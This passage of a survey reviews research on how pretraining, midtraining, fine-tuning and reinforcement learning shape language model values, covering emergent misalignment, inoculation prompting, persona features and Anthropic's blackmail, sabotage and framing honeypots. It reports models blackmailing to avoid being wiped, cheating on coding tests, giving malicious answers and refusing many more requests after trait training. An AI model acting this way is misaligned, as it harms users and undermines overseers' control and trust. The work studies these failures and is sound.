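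Demonstrations had a much larger effect, even though nobody had compiled them to teach opinions. After training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, Llama 3 3B's probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. After training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, the same model's probability of a neutral answer stayed about the same, but its probability of a supportive answer rose by 15 points. Each shift was toward the most common stance among the dataset's examples related to the test topics, which were 72 percent neutral in WildChat and 67 percent supportive in Alpaca.

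So the durability of the gap between Llama and Gemma depends equally on how strong their priors are and how much the comparisons related to freedom and love, which was probably very little.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

Comparing finished models can't show which part of pretraining caused their differences, so Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models from scratch to test one possible cause. Pretraining text contains a lot of fiction and research about AIs that deceive people or seize power. A model that learns from this text to expect AIs to act this way may do so itself when it takes the role of an AI.

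Researchers trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary text, and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 percent of synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and plot summaries, in which AIs faced high-stakes decisions. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

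Each test question described a situation and offered a good and a bad option. For example, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. Tice and colleagues had generated thousands of documents about situations like those in each of 2,671 questions, and none for another 1,503. The table shows the share of bad choices before any alignment training.

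| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Pretraining on documents about well-behaved AIs had a large effect, even on questions without matching documents, while documents about badly behaved AIs had a small effect that didn't carry over to such questions. Adding examples of good behavior also worked much better than removing discussion of AI, perhaps because a model trained on almost no text about the decisions it faces has little to guide it.

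All four models then went through the same training on demonstrations and preference pairs. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AIs made the bad choice 9 percent of the time, while the model with ordinary pretraining did so 34 percent of the time. By then, the model pretrained on text about badly behaved AIs also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear representation of bad behavior may be easier to train to avoid it.

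The documents could be introduced late in training. A model that read them only in the last 1 percent of its training as a base model made bad choices 15.2 percent of the time after alignment training, compared with 13.2 percent for the model that had read them throughout. But each condition had only one training run, and the models were too weak to be tested on anything more realistic than choosing between two options.

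Sometimes the effect of pretraining appears only after alignment training. Minder and colleagues measured how often their models gave answers that fit a list of intended values. At the end of pretraining, the model that had read documents about the intended persona scored 52.1 percent and the ordinary one 49.3 percent, a difference that could be chance. After identical further training, the scores were 66.7 and 55.2 percent. A test of the base model alone would have missed most of the difference. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* reports that in the open model OLMo-3, internal directions for character traits formed within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining. Later training changed how strongly the model expressed the traits but didn't erase the directions.

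### The same documents in a larger reasoning model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's earlier reasoning models. One copy of the model trained on about 340 million tokens of documents about well-behaved AIs, a second on the same amount about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither. All three then trained on mathematics, code and reasoning problems. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have hidden or strengthened the documents' effect.

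On the two-option questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the questions without matching documents. OpenAI also reports that the harm from the bad documents tended to disappear during reasoning training.

The order did not hold on more realistic tests. OpenAI ran seven chat tests, one of which used real ChatGPT conversations selected because they tend to draw out deception. The copy trained on documents about good AIs and the copy trained on documents about bad AIs scored about the same on five of the seven. The first did better in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, and the second did better on a benchmark of concern for people's well-being. The tests of agents, such as coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating, showed no significant difference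 on average between any of the three copies.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | About the size of o4-mini |
| Documents | 500 million to 5.5 billion tokens, mixed with other text | 340 million tokens, with no other text |
| Later training | Demonstrations and preference pairs, with some safety examples | Demonstrations and reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with no safety examples |
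| Tests | Two-option questions | The same questions, plus chat and agent tests |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in what the studies tested. Both found an effect on questions that resembled the documents, but only OpenAI also tested questions that were less similar. The effect on the shared questions may have been smaller partly because the larger model already rarely chose the bad option, which left less room for improvement.

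OpenAI also suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few, but Tice and colleagues got a large effect from 500 million, so the amount alone probably isn't the explanation unless larger models need much more. Model size could also matter in less predictable ways. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) tested a related midtraining method that worked on a model with 120 billion parameters but not reliably on versions with 30 or 550 billion.

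Both studies had a surprising result. On every chat test, both of OpenAI's copies with extra documents did at least as well as the copy without them, whether the AIs in the documents were good or bad. In the other study, reading about badly behaved AIs left the smaller model better off after alignment training. OpenAI hypothesizes that the documents may have mattered less as examples to follow than as a way to make the difference between good and bad behavior more prominent, so that later training could build on it. That would also explain the smaller model's result. OpenAI also raises the possibility that the documents made the models better at noticing tests.

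### When later data contradict the prior

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) controlled both a model's prior and the evidence it then trained on. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, and wrote two sets of midtraining documents about it. One set described AIs that follow a charter of fairness rules, and the other described AIs that choose the cheapest crews. They trained their largest model, with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of one set or the other, and then on 8,192 ambiguous demonstrations, in which the crews chosen under the charter were also the cheapest.

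When the rules later conflicted, the model that had read about the charter followed it 90 percent of the time, and the model that had read about costs chose the cheapest crews 92 percent of the time. The demonstrations were identical, so the documents determined how the models generalized from them. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models similarly learned different values from the same statements about cheese.

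Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2 percent, with ones that contradicted the rule from midtraining. The first model's adherence to the charter fell from 90 to 13 percent, and the second model's preference for the cheapest crews fell from 92 to 46 percent. In conversation, the first model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

The type of later training also mattered. In a smaller model that answered without reasoning first, training on the charter documents raised adherence by 34 percentage points when it came before demonstrations, but by only 8 points when it came before reinforcement learning on the same kind of ambiguous task. This supports the idea that reinforcement learning weakened the documents' effect in OpenAI's experiment. However, when the model reasoned before choosing, reinforcement learning reduced the effect only slightly. The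 model often reasoned about the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, but still chose the cheapest crews.

Later training can weaken a value without contradicting it. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 3,000 documents that linked AI to compassion for animals. It scored 77 percent on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40 percent for a model trained on questions and answers instead. That lead disappeared after further training on 5,000 ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. The documents totaled only about 5 million tokens, a hundredth of the smallest amount that Tice and colleagues used, which may be why their influence was less lasting.

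Both results depart from Bayes' rule. A learner choosing strictly between the charter and the cheapest crews would have abandoned the charter after 164 clear violations, but the network still followed it 13 percent of the time. The 5,000 irrelevant instructions also would not have affected such a learner. All training adjusts the same weights in a network, so a prior can fade without any evidence against it.

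### If the bias came from data

The inductive biases in these experiments came partly from earlier data, since Tice and colleagues changed their models' choices by adding about 1 percent to the pretraining text. But training on text about badly behaved AIs made one model slightly worse at first and better than the ordinary model after alignment training, so the effect also depended on how the network learned and what it was trained on next.

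Developers who download a finished base model often can't read the text that produced its leanings. Alignment data can still override those leanings where the examples clearly favor one side, and the 164 demonstrations outweighed far more midtraining text. But developers can write such examples only if they notice that the question is open. The people who assembled 77,000 comparisons were probably not thinking about whether freedom matters more than love, and their reward models differed on this depending on which company's model they started from.

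## Why can narrow training change a model's values broadly?

It took about 100,000 preference comparisons to remove most of the difference in how two reward models scored freedom and love. In other experiments, training a model on a few thousand programming examples changed how it answered questions about boredom, money and the future of humanity.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (briefly trained further) OpenAI's finished GPT-4o model on a small dataset of 6,000 requests for help with Python programs. Each request was followed by an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. When they then asked the model about subjects other than programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or expressed a wish to harm people. They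 called this emergent misalignment.

Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes, such as a class. The code requested for education also contained security flaws, so the flaws alone can't explain the change.

How often narrow training leads to misaligned answers varies greatly with the model and the data. Insecure code had the strongest effect on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). In later work by Edward Turner and colleagues, which used bad advice instead of code, a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time, as cited in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). But the larger Olmo-3.1-32B did so only 4.5 percent of the time after training on bad medical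 advice, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026).

Part of the explanation is probably that fine-tuning weakens a model's earlier alignment training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that even training on the most upvoted human answers to chemistry questions caused some broad misalignment, though the most downvoted answers caused more. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues also got the effect in a pretrained-only model, which had no alignment training to lose. They labeled the writer of the code either "Assistant" or "User_2", a second user. The table gives the share of misaligned answers after training.

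| Writer of the code | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| "User_2" | 1.6% | 5.6% |
| "Assistant" | 2.6% | 58.2% |

Misaligned answers were about ten times as common when the insecure code seemed to come from an assistant.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also found the effect in a version of GPT-4o without safety training. They produced it by training models on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user who needed money quickly asked for ideas, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice. Reinforcement learning had the same effect when a grader rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers, even though the model had no bad answers to imitate and received only scores for its own.

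### Political views from economics answers

Narrow training can change a model's values broadly even when the training data aren't harmful. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, wrote 200 questions about economics and answered them in dry academic prose with either a right-leaning or a left-leaning slant. The answers were factually defensible and passed moderation. GPT-4.1 models trained on them shifted toward the same slant on criminal justice, the environment and even vacation planning. Their answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed.

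On eight open questions of the form "What do you think about [group]?", the right-leaning model gave extreme answers 28 percent of the time, while the original model never did. The left-leaning model argued that redistributing power usually takes violence or a credible threat of it. The right-trained models also became more likely to choose right over left in questions about physical directions.

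A company could cause such a shift by accident. Training on 62 practical business and finance questions had about three quarters as much effect as training on the economics answers. Workplace advice that emphasized structural causes and the affected employee's perspective moved the model left 90 percent as far as the left-leaning economics answers did.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In Google's smaller Gemma-3 12B, the rightward shift was about a fifth as large and the leftward shift about half as large. Training on answers meant to be politically balanced also moved GPT-4.1 somewhat to the right, so the right-leaning slant may not have caused all of the rightward shift.

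The tone of the answers also mattered. Graham and colleagues rewrote accurate food-safety advice in the voice of a wellness magazine without changing its content. The model trained on it became less likely to challenge users' dangerous delusions, with its score on this falling from 0.74 to 0.58. Another model, trained on the opinions of a snobbish lover of classical music, moved politically right on some subjects and left on the environment. On a poster about the work, Graham and colleagues say that they don't yet know the mechanism, but that the models seem to adopt specific personas instead of becoming purely right-wing.

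### Inferring a character from an answer

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops this idea into a general account. To predict text well, a language model has to predict what the people and fictional characters in it will say, so pretraining teaches the model to simulate many characters, or personas, each with its own traits and goals. Later training selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, which answers the user. Training on an answer raises the probability of personas that would give that answer in that situation, and so makes the Assistant more like them.

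In one example, a model trained to use outdated names for birds also gives the number of US states as 38. The two subjects are unrelated, but a person who uses the old names is more likely to be living in the 19th century, and the country had 38 states for part of that century.

An invented example shows how little evidence such an inference can take. Suppose the Assistant could be careful, careless or malicious, with prior probabilities of 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005. Asked for ordinary code, these characters would write insecure code without disclosing it with probabilities of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.5. After two independent examples of such code, Bayes' rule gives

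$$P(\text{malicious})=\frac{0.005\times0.5^2}{0.98\times0.01^2+0.015\times0.2^2+0.005\times0.5^2}\approx0.64.$$

| | Careful | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 98% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| After one example | 64% | 20% | 16% |
| After two examples | 5% | 31% | 64% |

A malicious character is also malicious in conversations unrelated to code. Suppose the malicious character would give a bored user a harmful answer 30 percent of the time, and the other two characters never would. Training then raises the chance of a harmful answer from 0.15 percent to about 19 percent, although neither training example mentioned boredom.

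Now suppose the user asked for insecure code to show to a class, and all three characters would comply with a probability of 0.95. Each example multiplies the probability of each character by the same number, so their proportions don't change, and the malicious character stays at 0.5 percent whether there are two examples or 6,000. This would explain why the classroom version had no broad effect, and why it mattered so much whether the Assistant or another user had written the code.

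But a model could also learn to write insecure code and change nothing else, and this narrower rule fits the training data just as well. Which rule it learns therefore depends on its inductive bias. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments by Anna Soligo and others, who found that a network learns the general solution more easily than the narrow one. Zhang and colleagues also varied the learning-rate schedule, but found no run that clearly reduced broad misalignment while fitting the data equally well. Marks and colleagues suggest that networks tend to reuse what they already have, as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. A network that can already simulate a malicious character may need only a small change to make the Assistant resemble one.

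### Inoculation prompting

If the request changes what an answer implies about the Assistant, developers can alter the request to influence what the model learns. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction requesting the unwanted trait to the training examples, then leave it out when the model is used. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tried this in *Inoculation Prompting* with math solutions written in Spanish, all in capital letters. A model trained on these solutions normally picked up both habits. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English once the instruction was removed, but still often used capitals.

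Tan and colleagues then put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the insecure-code examples. The model still learned to write insecure code, but almost all of the broader misalignment disappeared. Training on harmless answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, had also caused emergent misalignment, and the same instruction reduced it. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model somehow treats such answers as a sign of ill will, and that the instruction provides another explanation for them.

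The instruction has to describe the trait. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a similarly worded one saying that users often ask for code did not. After Tan and colleagues taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, the instruction "You are Bob" worked about as well as telling it directly to speak Spanish. A similar experiment with a character called Alice, who wrote in capitals, was less successful.

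Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the network to change its behavior everywhere. But the model might learn to show the trait only when it sees the instruction or something like it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in *Conditional misalignment*. After inoculation on three datasets, models behaved well on the usual test questions but became misaligned when the prompt contained the inoculation instruction, a harmless instruction of similar form, or even one with the opposite meaning.

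The classroom version has the same weakness. GPT-4.1 trained on it gave misaligned answers when test questions included cues from the training prompts, such as a statement that the task was educational. This counts against the simplest version of the persona account. In the invented example, complying with a request for insecure code did not change the probabilities of the three characters, so under that account the Assistant should not have become malicious in any context.

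Mixing in ordinary training data can hide the problem in a similar way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent normal conversations. On ordinary questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1 percent. When the prompt also asked for answers formatted as Python code, the rates were 22.3 and 31.2 percent. They suggest that models can learn "conditional personas", so that the Assistant is a different character in different contexts.

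### Traces of characters inside the network

If training selects among characters that the model learned in pretraining, its internal activity should contain signs of them. Wang and colleagues looked for these signs in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the activity into simpler components called features. They trained the autoencoder on pretraining text, got 2.1 million features, and picked the 1,000 whose activity increased most in misaligned models. They then strengthened each one, a technique called steering, to see which affected behavior.

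The "toxic persona" feature had the strongest control over misalignment. In pretraining text, it is most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. It also became more active when only 5 percent of the training data was malicious, before misaligned answers appeared in the tests. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some of the reasoning models.

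In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature raised its misalignment rate to as much as 62 percent. They searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

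A simpler method uses persona vectors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that researchers average a model's internal activity when it shows a trait and when it doesn't, then subtract the second average from the first. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activity strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Marks and colleagues cite experiments by Runjin Chen and others with vectors for evil, flattery and making things up. The same vectors were involved whether a trait came from a prompt or from training, which supports the idea that training can select a character much as a prompt does.

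These findings suggest that personas are more than a figure of speech, but they don't show that the misaligned models had all become the same evil character. Several of the other features Wang and colleagues found concern sarcasm. Different training sets also produced different mixes of bad behavior, none of which matched the effect of a single feature. Marks and colleagues add that the evidence for their own account could look stronger than it is if features carried over from pretraining are the easiest for researchers to interpret.

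### Can the account predict results in advance?

After an experiment, it is easy to think of a character who would have behaved that way. The invented example gave 64 percent for "malicious" because it assumed that a malicious programmer was more likely than a careless one to write insecure code. If both had a 0.5 probability of writing it, two examples would make "careless" 74 percent likely and "malicious" 25 percent. Nobody measured these probabilities before the insecure-code experiments, and few people would have predicted that liking out-of-tune recorders would make a model malicious.

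The calculation also predicts more misalignment than was observed. After 6,000 examples, the malicious character would be practically certain. Yet when 90 percent of its training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 25 percent of the time, even to prompts that resembled that data. A malicious character might hide its intentions most of the time, but that explanation would fit almost any rate of misaligned answers. Marks and colleagues themselves think it is somewhat too strong to treat fine-tuning strictly as Bayesian updating.

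Graham and colleagues tested one way to predict the effects of training beforehand. They put five training examples in the original model's prompt and observed how its other answers changed. For the economics data, this usually predicted the direction of the shift correctly but underestimated its size. The method missed the most serious case, because the model prompted with insecure code did not become broadly misaligned. They think this is because a prompt can't override safety training.

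Li and colleagues made more successful predictions without referring to characters. They collected 822 real user prompts that a model could answer harmfully, and used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each prompt was from the fine-tuning data. The closer a prompt was to the data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73.

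The form of the data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote some advice as computer code and some code as advice, without changing the content. The code versions caused 52.5 percent less misalignment on average. They also tested whether there is a single internal direction for misalignment. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction found with insecure code raised misalignment from 4.5 to 15.3 percent. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered it to 1.3 percent.

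They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona, partly because models that were merely told to be evil mostly didn't show the same relationship with distance, though Olmo, one of the four models compared, did. Distance also predicts where a change will appear better than it explains what the change will be. For example, it doesn't explain why a model trained on flawed code would praise Nazis instead of just making more mistakes. The persona account offers an explanation, and it can accommodate the effect of distance if the Assistant's character can vary with context.

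Another of Li and colleagues' results is harder to explain on this account. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question changed how harmful the answers were, with an average spread of 50 to 75 points on a 100-point scale. Random tokens shouldn't give the model any information about the Assistant's character. Marks and colleagues describe similar effects of meaningless text as bugs in the simulation, comparable to changing how a character behaves by getting the story's author drunk. That may be right, but unless researchers can identify the bugs in advance, they could use this explanation to dismiss any result that conflicts with the account.

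### Is there anything besides the Assistant?

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, are also unsure how much of a model's behavior the Assistant's character explains. The possibilities range from a network that has alien goals of its own and only plays the Assistant to one that, like an operating system, runs characters but has no goals.

They describe a case in between, in which a developer trains a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. It could learn to use Alice for most questions and Bob for questions about the Olympics. Neither character would lie, but the system as a whole would be deceptive, and checking each character's honesty would not reveal this.

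One experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that a model's preferences can extend beyond the Assistant character. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a harmless math problem and a plan to poison a city's water. The model continued the message with the result that led to the math problem 88 percent of the time, and with the other result 1 percent of the time. Across many such messages, the pretrained version usually gave the two results about equal probability. Marks and colleagues say the evidence doesn't settle whether the network itself acquired preferences or the Assistant's traits spread to the other characters it simulates. They also say that longer reinforcement learning could make future models less like characters from their pretraining text.

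### When does a habit stay where the model learned it?

A new habit sometimes stays within the context in which a model was trained, but it can also spread. OpenAI once rewarded a model for using metaphors about creatures while it played a nerdy persona, and the model later mentioned goblins in unrelated conversations. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict when habits will spread. It proposes that a default persona influences a model's behavior in every context, while local personas affect only particular ones. Under this model, if the training context brings out a persona close to the default, training changes what the two personas have in common, and the habit spreads.

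They taught two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, four habits: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering users and cheating on coding tests. Each time, the model trained under one of 15 system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a conversation. This made 120 fine-tuned models. Zhao and colleagues defined the narrowness of a habit as

$$\text{rate under the training prompt}-\text{average rate under other prompts}.$$

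After Qwen learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it did so in 56.0 percent of its answers under that prompt and 39.4 percent under other prompts, a difference of 16.6 percentage points.

Before training, researchers measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state. Habits trained under prompts that moved it farther tended to be narrower, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. To test whether distance was a cause, they first trained a model to respond under a "Playful Mentor" prompt as it would by default, then taught it to cheat under that prompt. The habit's narrowness was −0.1 points, compared with 18.5 without the earlier training, so the model cheated about as often under other prompts.

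Penalizing changes to the model's default behavior during training can also keep a habit from spreading. With the penalty, Qwen still mentioned goblins in 61.0 percent of its answers under the training prompt, but in only 4.5 percent under others. In a reinforcement learning experiment, the penalty reduced cheating from 42–55 percent to at most 0.2 percent, even under the training prompt, and kept most of the gains in accuracy. Inoculation prompting left the cheating rate between 23 and 45 percent.

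Zhao and colleagues measured distance before training and then changed it deliberately, so their evidence is stronger than an explanation based on character given after the fact. But their measure compares average internal activity under different prompts, so it may pick up differences unrelated to character. Their results might only mean that habits spread between contexts that the network represents similarly, which would also fit Li and colleagues' findings. The relationship between distance and spread also varied between habits, and Zhao and colleagues tested only explicit system prompts. They say distance can help rank training contexts by how far a habit is likely to spread, but can't give a calibrated estimate of how far it will.

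## Can better training data fix how values generalize?

Training on insecure code changed how models behaved in conversations unrelated to code. If good behavior can spread the same way, developers don't need an example for every situation, as long as they can find examples that lead a model to the right general rule.

### Refusals with and without reasons

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, an AI agent that handles a company's email learns that a man is about to wipe the agent and is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to fix this. Anthropic used three honeypots, which are tests that give a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. One was the blackmail test, and the other two gave the model chances to sabotage research and to frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved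 22 percent of the time on average across the three.

The researchers first generated scenarios much like the tests and trained the model on about 10,000 of the resulting transcripts. They kept only transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave, yet misconduct fell only to 15 percent.

Next, they told the model that wrote the responses to act openly, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, then removed these instructions before training. The assistant still refused, but it now tended to discuss its ethical reasons. In one transcript, it declines to alter performance data because that would falsify records, and decides to document the problem and raise it through proper channels. Training on such responses cut misconduct to about 3 percent.

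The most efficient data looked much less like the tests. It consisted of conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. For example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network to let automated defenses disrupt without human approval. The assistant declines to name a figure, suggests ways to speed up approvals, and says the decision should involve the grid's operations teams and leadership.

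| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Refusals in test-like scenarios, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More refusals with ethical reasoning, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice, without the step that improves the users' questions | 2% |
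| Advice, without the step that rewrites the answers | 19% |

The model trained on the advice also had a better overall score for misaligned behavior on a wider automated assessment than the models trained on 30 or 85 million tokens of test-like data. Anthropic had trained two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on test-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in other ways too, so this comparison is less conclusive. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on test-like scenarios risky because it reduces misconduct on the test but may leave the model almost as misaligned elsewhere.

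### Do reasons rule out the wrong rules?

One explanation for these results is that a stated reason helps distinguish between motives that would lead to the same refusal. An assistant might refuse to alter records because that would deceive people, or because someone would probably notice. Both motives predict the refusal, so a refusal alone doesn't change the odds between them. But suppose an assistant that cares about deception would write a certain explanation 40 percent of the time, and one that worries about getting caught would write it 4 percent of the time. Each example with that explanation then multiplies the odds in favor of caring about deception by 10.

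But the explanations fit the rule "refuse in cases like these and give ethical reasons" just as well, and a model that learned this rule might not apply the reasons anywhere else. In the experiment by Baines and colleagues, a model quoted the charter's rules and still chose the cheapest crews. Reasons help only if the model tends to connect what it writes with what it does. Claude Sonnet 4 apparently does, since it behaved better itself after being trained on giving other people advice.

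Another possibility is that the reasons mattered less than the overall quality of the responses. The clearest evidence comes from tests that skipped steps in producing the advice data. Claude first drafted a dilemma and improved the user's question. It then answered the question under instructions to follow Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Finally, it rewrote the answer to fit the constitution better. Skipping the step that improved the questions raised misconduct to 2 percent, an increase within the margin of error. Skipping the final rewrite raised it to 19 percent, hardly better than no extra training.

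So a wide range of dilemmas is not enough if the answers are mediocre. But the answers probably contained reasons before the rewrite, because the model had part of the constitution in its instructions when it wrote them. The rewrite may have improved those reasons or changed the advice. The refusals are ambiguous in the same way, because the instructions that led the assistant to explain itself also told it to be open and defer to humans. A cleaner test would delete the reasons from the rewritten answers and keep the advice.

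Two other results suggest that quality matters. When Kutasov and colleagues selected refusals with the preference model used in Claude's training, the results were even worse than when they only checked that the assistant had refused. They think this model was a poor judge of how an agent should behave. When they cut each dataset to exactly 8,000 transcripts, the results they remeasured were similar, so the amount of data doesn't explain the differences. They conclude that teaching principles can work better than demonstrations alone, and that the two work best together.

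### Filling gaps in alignment training

Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail came from a gap in the training data. Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training consisted of chats without tool use, whereas in the honeypots the model acted through email and other software. They suggest that a model relies on what it learned in pretraining when alignment training has such a gap, so it treats the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and does what an AI in that story would do. In the research sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

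They also considered whether the misconduct came from alignment training that accidentally rewarded it, or from training on other tasks. They rejected both explanations, partly because further reinforcement learning made a smaller Claude model behave better. But that training used tasks aimed at reducing harmful behavior, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of training on coding or other work.

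If a model falls back on pretraining, developers can try to change what it falls back on. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on invented blog posts, podcast transcripts and other documents about Claude's constitution, along with stories about AIs that live up to it. A large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories narrate an AI's thoughts as it stays calm or sets boundaries in a difficult conversation. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure whether these details mattered, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

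The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI's documents about well-behaved AIs had no clear effect on its agents' behavior after reasoning training. This may be because Anthropic's later training rewarded harmless behavior, while OpenAI's rewarded correct solutions. Anthropic's documents also did not fully determine how its model described itself. The model gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what it believes itself, and this difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

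In another, much simpler remedy, Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions to chats in which users make harmful requests, and made the system prompts more varied and complex. The tools were irrelevant to the requests, and the users' messages stayed the same. When the training data included these chats, the model improved somewhat faster on the honeypots during reinforcement learning. If harmful requests never appear alongside tools, "avoid harm when there are no tools" fits the data as well as "avoid harm" does, and the added descriptions remove that ambiguity. But the system prompts changed at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the tool descriptions.

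### What a model learns from health questions

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, June 2026) tested whether rewards could make good behavior spread. The team chose 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about serious risks. They used a language model to write realistic conversations that test these traits in 12 fields, from law to creative writing, each with its own criteria for a good answer. They replaced 5 percent of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared that model with one that received the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

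The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 tests that other people had developed or OpenAI already used, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on 3.

In a stricter experiment, all the added conversations were about health. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health and declined significantly on one, with an average gain of 11.3 points across all 19. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. The training conversations fit "be honest about health" as well as "be honest", but the model evidently learned something closer to the second rule. Good behavior spread beyond the narrow domain it was trained in, as bad behavior does in emergent misalignment.

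Such a result is easier to understand if different kinds of good behavior are related. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment tests and found that models that did well on one test tended to do slightly better on others. The average correlation was only 0.107, but a single factor accounted for 28 percent of the variation, compared with the 15 to 21 percent expected if the scores were unrelated. So training on one trait could plausibly help with others, but the correlations are too weak to treat alignment as a single quantity.

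The most informative control used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. That model did not improve significantly on any of 10 tests, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on 7. As with Anthropic's advice data, training on difficult situations wasn't enough without good judgments about how to handle them. The model rewarded for the traits also did at least as well as the comparison model in science, mathematics, coding and following instructions.

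The averages understate how much of the improvement comes from refusals. The model trained on the traits refused 23.9 percent of the requests in the alignment tests, while the other model refused 13.2 percent. In everyday chats, the rates were 2.7 and 1.5 percent. The model trained on the traits got a perfect score on a test of whether models encourage emotional dependence, but it refused 40 percent of those requests, up from 7 percent.

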